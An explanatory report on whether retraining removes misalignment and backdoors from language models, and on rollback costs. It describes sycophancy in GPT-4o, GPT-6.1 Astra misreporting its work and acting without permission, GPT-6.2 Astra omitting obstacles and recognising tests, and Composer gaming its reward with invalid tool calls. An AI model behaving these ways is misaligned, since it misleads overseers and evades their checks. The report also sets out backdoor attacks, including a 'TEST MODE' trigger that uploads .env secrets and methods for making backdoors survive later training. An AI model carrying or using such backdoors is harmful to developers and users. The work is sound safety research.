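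In a repair experiment, OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. They measured misalignment with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, gives slightly different figures of 30 steps, 120 examples and 0% misalignment.

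As in the pretraining experiments, examples that contradict the bad behaviour were effective, but the model's answers to questions unrelated to code improved too. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for this wider improvement, a pattern in the model's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona" because it is strongest on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. If training on insecure code strengthens one general tendency, good examples in a single area can weaken that tendency in other areas too.

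Retraining on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5% in 35 steps. However, the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data may mainly suppress the broader misbehaviour, while data from the original area does more to reverse the training that caused it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other types of misalignment.

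A model repaired in this way can still have something like a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

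Benign training clearly removed most of the misaligned behaviour, leaving little even when the cue was present. For comparison, Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 65% of questions with a coding context before any repair, though the questions were not identical.

Mixing good and bad examples hid the misalignment far more effectively. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the coding cue raised the rate to 22.3%. The model can fit such a mixture by behaving badly around code and well elsewhere, so nobody has to plant a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated misalignment in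 chat but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Developers can look for a backdoor by making their test questions resemble the suspect data. If they know the data included insecure code, they can ask about philosophy or personal problems in a coding format and see whether the answers change. If they don't know which data was bad, they are unlikely to guess the cue that triggers the backdoor.

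## A coding agent built on a poisoned base model

Companies often build products on models that someone else trained. Cursor, which makes programming software, did this with Composer 2, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from an open model called Kimi K2.5, gave it more pretraining with an emphasis on code, and then trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nothing in that account suggests that Kimi K2.5 is poisoned. But a company that starts from another company's model usually can't check the data it was trained on, so if the model has a backdoor, the company depends on its own training to remove it.

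In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training is enough. They planted a backdoor in three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might. The trigger was a code comment containing "TEST MODE". When the agent read this comment, it sent the attacker's server a file called .env, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. A real attacker could put the comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to open the file. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but never saw the developer's training data.

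### Attack success at each stage

The developer first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing software problems, with 3,000 updates of eight records each, or almost five passes through the data. The developer then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks, in which the agent made four attempts at each task. An attempt received full reward for solving the problem, partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one, and no reward if it produced no change. None of this data contained the trigger.

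To measure how often the attack succeeded, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in each of 100 partly completed tasks and checked whether the agent's next response contained the upload command.

| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
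| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 29% for a result of 20%, and about 3% to 14% for a result of 7%. The sample is large enough to show that supervised fine-tuning removed most, but not all, of the attack's success, though not to show whether reinforcement learning changed the rate by a few points.

When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in each task, the success rate of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This could easily be noise. If six prompts started working and none stopped, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If eight started and two stopped, the figure is 11%. Zhan and colleagues don't report which prompts changed, and this was the largest of six such comparisons for ordinary backdoors. In an earlier version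 of the experiment, however, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 51% to 70% in the same setting, a rise too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Zhan and colleagues don't settle why these increases happened or whether they would happen again.

The earlier version is also a reason to interpret the table cautiously. It used the same training procedure, but the data for planting the backdoor, training it away and testing it partly overlapped. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack still worked on 40% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The planting data and the developer's data had only two complete records in common, so exact duplicates can't explain the difference. Shared tasks might explain it, but the researchers didn't test this.

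Even an 8% chance of an upload per response is a poor result for the developer, because an attacker can put the comment in many files and one upload is enough to lose the passwords. If an agent read the comment ten times, with an independent 8% chance of an upload each time, the chance of at least one upload would be 57%. The encounters wouldn't be fully independent, since the same agent would be reading the same comment.

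The attack has an obvious weakness, which is that it made the largest model much worse at coding. The model solved 101 of 300 standard software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor, 20 afterwards, and 14 after the developer's training. A developer who compared the model with the supplier's published scores would know something was wrong, and nobody would release an agent that had become worse with training. The smaller models did improve with the developer's training. The one with 7 billion parameters went from 13 problems solved to 27, and its backdoor still worked on a fifth of the test prompts.

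### Why reinforcement learning left the backdoor in place

Agents that do other kinds of work show similar results. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a customer service agent with a backdoor that leaked users' personal details, then gave it three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents, where a short period of reinforcement learning restored abilities that planting the backdoor had damaged but left the backdoor essentially unchanged.

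Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on whether the agent completes the task. Without the trigger, the agent never performs the planted action during training, so the reward cannot penalize it. Even if the trigger did appear, an agent that uploaded the password file and then fixed the bug would receive the full reward.

The coding result also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that reinforcement learning preserved nearly everything in the model, including the backdoor. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. Multiplying these gives a very rough measure of how far each stage could move the parameters, and by that measure reinforcement learning could move them only 1/2,000 as far. A company that does far more reinforcement learning, as Cursor did, might get a different result.

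### How a clean update changes a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain the effect of supervised fine-tuning with a short calculation. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the planted response when the trigger is present. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of this loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. One clean update with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_c$. The backdoor loss then becomes approximately

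$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

The dot product $g_b \cdot g_c$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.1 and the backdoor gradient is (2, 0), so only the first parameter affects the backdoor. The backdoor loss starts at 0.50, so the model gives the planted response a probability of 61%.

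| Gradients | Clean gradient | Dot product | New backdoor loss | Probability of planted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.30 | 74% |
| At right angles | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Opposed | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0.70 | 50% |

One clean step strengthens the backdoor if the gradients are aligned, leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles and weakens it if they are opposed. The developer can't tell these cases apart by watching the clean loss, because the agent gets better at its job in all three. By the same approximation, the clean loss falls by $\eta$ times the squared length of the clean gradient, which is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three rows.

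In the coding models, the gradients were opposed. Zhan and colleagues divided the dot product by the length of the backdoor gradient and got −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so the formula correctly predicts that clean training would erode all three backdoors. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the most attack success, which could be because its value was closest to zero or because its backdoor was the strongest to begin with.

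To separate the effects of backdoor strength and gradient alignment, the researchers made many variants of one poisoned model. Among variants with similar alignment, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants with similar strength, success generally rose with alignment, although not smoothly. Strength probably matters because clean training has to raise a strong backdoor's loss a long way before the model stops giving the planted response.

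In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, training on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, as a control, didn't change the attack success rates of eight planted backdoors, each triggered by three random words. Such text has little to do with the triggers or the planted responses, so a dot product near zero is a reasonable guess. However, the control lasted only 20 updates. In separate pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor did weaken slowly over a much longer run of clean text.

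The dot product also shrinks as the model learns to reproduce the developer's examples, whatever the angle between the gradients. This may be why another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 records lowered the 7-billion-parameter coding model's rate only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then switched to 4,871 records the model hadn't seen, and 3,100 further updates lowered the rate to 2%.

Fresh data looks like a promising repair, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The new records came from agents that had failed at their tasks, and the researchers didn't check whether training on failures made the agent worse. They also continued the run on the old data for only 800 updates after the switch, and it stayed at 16% during that time.

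*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes a related problem in classifiers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers only the loss on clean data, so a poisoned model can stay in a "backdoor region" where the loss is low on both clean and backdoored data. Pushing the parameters further from their starting point helped the model leave this region, with little harm to its clean performance. This fits the Llama experiments, in which larger training steps stopped backdoors much sooner.

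The formula is reliable only for one small step. Both gradients change during training, so the effect of thousands of steps may not be predictable from the first. The formula also doesn't explain why Boisvert and colleagues found so little erosion. Attack success rates for their customer service agents stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. The rate for their web-browsing agents stayed at 100%, even though the clean examples came from the same dataset used to plant the backdoor.

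### Attackers who prepare for later training

An attacker who expects a developer to retrain the model can design a backdoor to survive retraining. In the coding experiment, Zhan and colleagues adjusted the poisoned models before release to strengthen the backdoor and keep clean training from weakening it. For this they used their own clean examples, on different tasks from the developer's. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both stages for the ordinary backdoor. After both stages, the success rate was 22% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest. Each of the three models solved at least as many software problems as its counterpart with an ordinary backdoor.

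The adjusted models had slightly positive dot products, so the first step of clean fine-tuning should have strengthened their backdoors. Clean fine-tuning still weakened the backdoors overall, but the adjustment slowed the weakening.

In an earlier paper, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced P-Trojan, an attack that looks for a trigger whose gradient resembles that of a normal task. They used it to plant a backdoor in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that classified film reviews as positive or negative. After clean training on the same task and then on programming and mathematics, the attack kept 99% to 100% of its original success rate. An ordinary backdoor in the largest model disappeared completely.

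In the smallest model, the similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger, where 1 means the same direction. Clean training on film reviews left P-Trojan at 100% and reduced the ordinary backdoor to 70%. Under the simple rule, the ordinary backdoor should have grown, because its similarity was positive. Cui and colleagues measured similarity at the model's last layer instead of across all its parameters, which may be why the sign didn't predict the result.

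P-Trojan's persistence also depended on the film reviews that the researchers kept mixing into the programming and mathematics training. Developers often mix in earlier material like this to stop a model from losing old skills. When the researchers left the reviews out, attack success in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and its accuracy on reviews fell too. The attack ties the backdoor to a useful skill, so a developer who trains the model to keep that skill also preserves the backdoor.

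The near-perfect figures did not carry over to coding agents. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-parameter model, using the earlier, overlapping data, it kept a 52% success rate after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. Li and colleagues similarly found that some published attacks that had worked well on older or larger models failed on the models they tested.

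In the pretraining experiments, training that contradicted the planted behaviour usually removed it, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests should be harder to preserve through safety training. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got around this by making the planted behaviour more like the model's normal safe behaviour, which gives safety training less to correct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three passes of safety training reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 95.2% to zero, but reduced theirs only from 98.6% to 98.1%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their backdoor still had a success rate of 95.7% after safety training.

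Longer safety training eventually worked on the smaller model. The backdoor's success rate was 85.6% after five passes and 4.3% after seven. But the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 47.2% to 38.1%, and more than half of that loss came in the first three passes, which had almost no effect on the backdoor. A developer watching both numbers would have had good reason to stop too early. Zhang, Sun and colleagues didn't train the repaired model any further, so the 4.3% may understate how much of the backdoor remained.

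### Inherited poison has no expiry date

The operator of a spam filter with a ten-week training window knows when the last poisoned message will leave the training data. In the centroid detector, the poison's influence never quite disappears, but it has a fixed half-life. A developer who inherits a backdoor can't predict its decline this way, because the effect of ordinary updates depends on how strong the backdoor is, what the new data contains and whether the attacker planned for them. In the 7-billion-parameter coding model, the first 3,000 clean updates cut attack success to a fifth of its original level. If the next 3,000 had done the same, the rate would have fallen to about 4%, but it was 17%.

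A company may also start each new product from the supplier's model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, started from the published parameters of Kimi K2.5. If a base model reused this way had a backdoor, the second product would start with it at full strength, even if work on the first had weakened it.

One poisoned base model could affect many others. Public repositories hold millions of models, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a large share are modified versions of relatively few base models. People download, modify and re-upload these models, so a developer may not know where a model came from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes statistical tests for whether two models share an origin, and methods that let a supplier prove how it trained a model. If someone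 discovered a backdoor in a base model, the tests could help find the models derived from it. A proof of training would help less if the supplier had unknowingly used poisoned data.

Further training can also change what a trigger does. After Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor in their models, the old trigger set off the new action instead of the original one in 19 of 115 cases. Testing only for the original action would have made those models appear clean. Planting a new behaviour also erased a smaller share of old backdoors when a model had several (about 36%) than when it had only one (56%).

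A developer who suspects an inherited backdoor has few good ways to confirm it. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model. It flagged every task that contained the trigger, but also 97% of normal customer service tasks and all normal web tasks. Blocking the agent's access to unknown servers would stop the password upload even if the developer never detected the backdoor. But an attacker could instead choose an action the agent needs for its work, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

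Rollback doesn't help either, because the earliest version this developer has is the supplier's model, in which the backdoor works every time. To replace that model, the developer would have to start from a different base model and repeat all the later training.

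## GPT-4o in April 2025: rolling back a deployed model

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had a good earlier version to return to. The update was faulty rather than an attack, and OpenAI attributes the problem to changes in its own training and reports no planted data. The repair is still a useful test of rollback because a developer would use the same procedure on a poisoned model.

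### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff then spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that, besides complimenting users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives at the start of each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm, but it left the model's parameters as they were, so it suppressed the flattery without removing it. This kind of fix also depends on knowing what to suppress, and a developer can't write a useful instruction against a backdoor without knowing what the backdoor does.

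On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### A reward that favoured agreement

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings can reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

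A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once $w$ is above one third. If two changes to training each add 0.2 to a weight that starts at 0, a developer who tests either change alone finds that the honest answer still gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. With both changes, the weight is 0.4 and the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.68.

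The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so a fault caused by the combination can appear only in tests of the finished model.

### What the tests missed

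The finished model did well in most of those tests, and its results on prepared sets of questions were generally good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

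OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well in the trial as well as in training, and adding more users would hardly have fixed this. A fixed set of trusted examples, like the one recommended for spam filters at Gmail's scale, avoids this problem but catches only the faults that somebody thought to include.

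The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

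### Why going back was easy

The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI learned of it within days. No newer version had replaced the faulty one. The previous version had been in service until that week, so OpenAI already knew how it behaved with real users and did not need to train a replacement. The company could replace the model for everyone because ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls.

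However, the rollback discarded any improvements in the update along with the fault. It also restored only the earlier level of sycophancy, which OpenAI described as more balanced but did not call ideal. It could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI also benefited from starting each update again from a pretrained model, because a bad reward in one update doesn't automatically affect the next. It could leave the reward out of the next update or give it less weight. A developer that starts each update from the parameters of the last one is in a much worse position if it finds the fault late.

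### What it costs to go back further

In a chain of updates like this, poison that enters with update $a$ and comes to light after update $b$ may affect every version from $a$ to $b$. The developer can return to the version before $a$ and give up all the later improvements, or replay the updates without the poison. If update $i$ costs $c_i$ to train and testing the final result costs $T$, replaying costs

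$$C = \sum_{i=a}^{b} c_i + T$$

A spam filter that retrains from scratch each night avoids most of this work. Each night's filter is independent of the last, so the operator needs to retrain only once, however long the attack went unnoticed. With ten weeks of stored mail, or 10,000 messages, the operator removes the attack emails and recounts the words in the rest, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes. An operator who knows only that the attack began 30 days ago can drop all the mail since then. That leaves about 5,700 messages, well above the minimum of 2,000 recommended in SpamAssassin's manual. Dropping that mail removes all the attack's poison from the training data, but leaves the new filter untrained on the last month's spam.

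A language model that its developer updates every day is more expensive to repair. Let each update take six hours on 1,000 AI chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $12,000 in total. The poison enters with the first update, and the developer finds it after 30. Rolling back requires no training but loses a month of improvements. Replaying all 30 updates costs $360,000, and new updates fall due in the meantime. If $n$ updates are waiting and each takes a fraction $h$ of a day, the developer catches up after

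$$d = \frac{nh}{1-h}$$

days. Six-hour updates give $h = 0.25$, so catching up takes ten days, enough for the 30 old updates and ten new ones. With twelve-hour updates it takes 30 days. If each update takes a full day, the developer never catches up without using more chips or skipping some updates.

The developer also has to decide how far back to go. If it knows the trigger and has saved every version, it can test the middle one and use the result to choose which half to search next, so five tests are enough for 30 versions. Storage isn't much of an obstacle, since 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model take up 60 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. But the search can pick a version that is already poisoned, because the first poisoned examples may arrive well before the backdoor is strong enough to measure. In the Llama experiments, some backdoors also disappeared from the measurements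 and later returned. It would be safer to go back several versions further than the one the search finds.

Poison scattered through a pretraining corpus leaves almost no clean checkpoints, so the developer has to repeat nearly the whole run. The research group Epoch AI uses this formula to estimate what a training run costs:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

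The peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the training achieves. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. With Epoch AI's peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$, a utilisation of 40% and the same price of $2 an hour, a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips, and costs about $140 million. This is nearly 400 times the cost of replaying the 30 daily updates, and all the later training would still have to follow.

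The largest runs now cost more than this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the cost of a frontier model's final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

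A developer repeating a training run would still have the results of the research behind it, so it wouldn't have to repeat all of that work. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that was for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Much of the rest paid for experiments and other research.

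The cost also falls if the poison came late. If it all entered in the last tenth of pretraining and the developer has a checkpoint from just before, repeating that part of the $140 million run costs $14 million. Without such a checkpoint, many developers would probably rather spend the money on a successor. They could filter the poison out of the successor's data and try to suppress the behaviour in the current model until the successor is ready.

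### A new version every five hours

Cursor has updated its agent Composer much as in the daily example, but faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains the agent on its users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it isn't significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days.

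The method improved Composer 1.5. In a comparison run with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Replaying such updates would be harder than just repeating the computation. Jackson and colleagues release new versions quickly, partly so that the data comes from the model they are training or one nearly identical to it. They warn that training on data from a different model is more difficult and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. After a 30-day rollback, nearly all the stored conversations would come from models other than the one being trained.

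The poison might also have affected those conversations. For example, an attacker could open many accounts and use false feedback to teach a coding agent to add an unnecessary software library to people's projects. Most users wouldn't notice and would leave the library in place. If the reward counts lasting edits as successes, these honest users would then reinforce the habit. Deleting the attacker's feedback would leave the honest users' rewards in the data, much as deleting the emails from a dictionary attack leaves legitimate mail that the poisoned filter labelled as spam. The developer could discard the whole month's data and collect new reactions to a clean model, but this requires real users and takes time.

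Jackson and colleagues report no attack, but they found two faults in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward again.

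In both cases Cursor corrected the reward, and the account mentions no rollback. Correcting the reward is probably better than a rollback when the fault is visible. The behaviour occurs in ordinary use, so the corrected reward can start to penalise it in the next cycle, and the developer keeps the model's other improvements. A corrected reward would do little against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in users' work. Frequent updates help a developer correct visible faults sooner, but they also mean that the last clean model is more versions back by the time anyone finds a hidden fault.

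### Costs outside training

A developer that goes back to a version it has already released can use the old safety tests, but a replayed model is new and has to be tested again. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives some idea of how long one outside test takes. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help people misuse biology, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Developers can run several such tests at once, so these 18 days don't have to be added to the time other tests take.

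Repeating the tests can reveal that a newer model has lost a safeguard. With its external filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although an earlier model had refused them under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

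An old version may need new tests too. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra can withstand jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. A model from before those rounds might not withstand them, so rolling back to remove one weakness could bring back several others.

Other companies' software can also depend on the newer version. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's programming interface preserves the model's reasoning when an application edits the start of a conversation, and that OpenAI refers developers to a migration guide. A company that had rewritten its application for the new behaviour might need to change it again after a rollback. A rollback could also break less obvious adjustments, such as instructions refined until one model followed them reliably.

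Users get attached to the way a model talks. People who tried the faulty GPT-4o before its release liked it, so the rollback presumably took away a model that some of them preferred. OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a sudden change of personality may matter more to them than a small change in accuracy. Users had only five days to get attached to this version, but a developer that finds a backdoor after a year would withdraw a model that people had used every day.

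None of this helps with copies that the developer doesn't control. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing a model with downloadable parameters, or weights, to do more safety testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

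A developer also can't roll back models that others have built on those parameters. If the developer of Kimi K2.5 found a fault in it, they could publish a corrected version and warn people, but Cursor, which trained Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, would have to decide whether to repeat that training. A fault can also pass to a developer's own next model, as an odd habit in OpenAI's models did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

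A developer avoids most of these problems if it finds the fault before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). As with GPT-4o, there was no sign of an attack.

The model had become worse in two respects. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it had improved in being less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and having it persist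 through difficulties. If the same training made the model both more persistent and more likely to overstep, OpenAI might have struggled to remove the overstepping without losing the persistence.

In 2025, before the sycophancy incident, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress and rarely to stop a release. After the incident, it promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a release, and about 17 months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason. Because the model was never released to the public, no users had to switch models and no applications had to be adapted.

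The decision still had drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Scrapping a faulty version also sometimes means keeping an earlier one that is only less faulty. The decision left GPT-6 Astra in service, and the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that this model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

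OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. It therefore did not need to repeat the most expensive stage of training, as long as the faults came from later stages or later training could correct them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new model for the hardest projects.

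It isn't clear how fully OpenAI solved the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety document OpenAI published with the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the honesty problem in the cancelled model, although a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

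GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. That weakens any check before release, because a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass the check and still misbehave in ordinary use. The absence of a test would then work like a trigger present in all ordinary use.

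## OpenAI's goblin habit: tracing a behaviour to its cause

A rollback was enough for GPT-4o because the fault arrived with a single update. Another fault in OpenAI's models grew over several generations, so going back one version would only have reduced it. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models behind ChatGPT used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced this habit to a reward it used to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The fault was accidental, but a developer tracing a poisoned update would have to answer many of the same questions.

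### From a word count to a reward

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The count showed that the habit had grown when the model changed, but not which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI didn't find the result especially alarming. A word can still be very rare after a rise of 175%, for example if it goes from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000.

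The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" in over half of their conversations. Other users suggested that the word was a watermark, or that engineers' jokes about gremlins are a compact way to describe a messy system. Both explanations fitted what users could see but were wrong or at least incomplete.

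OpenAI also found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personalities. Users can choose a personality, which adds instructions to the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

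This narrowed the search but didn't identify the cause. The Nerdy prompt tells the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead it to mention goblins sometimes without any fault in training. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. A third of the mentions came from answers that didn't use the Nerdy prompt.

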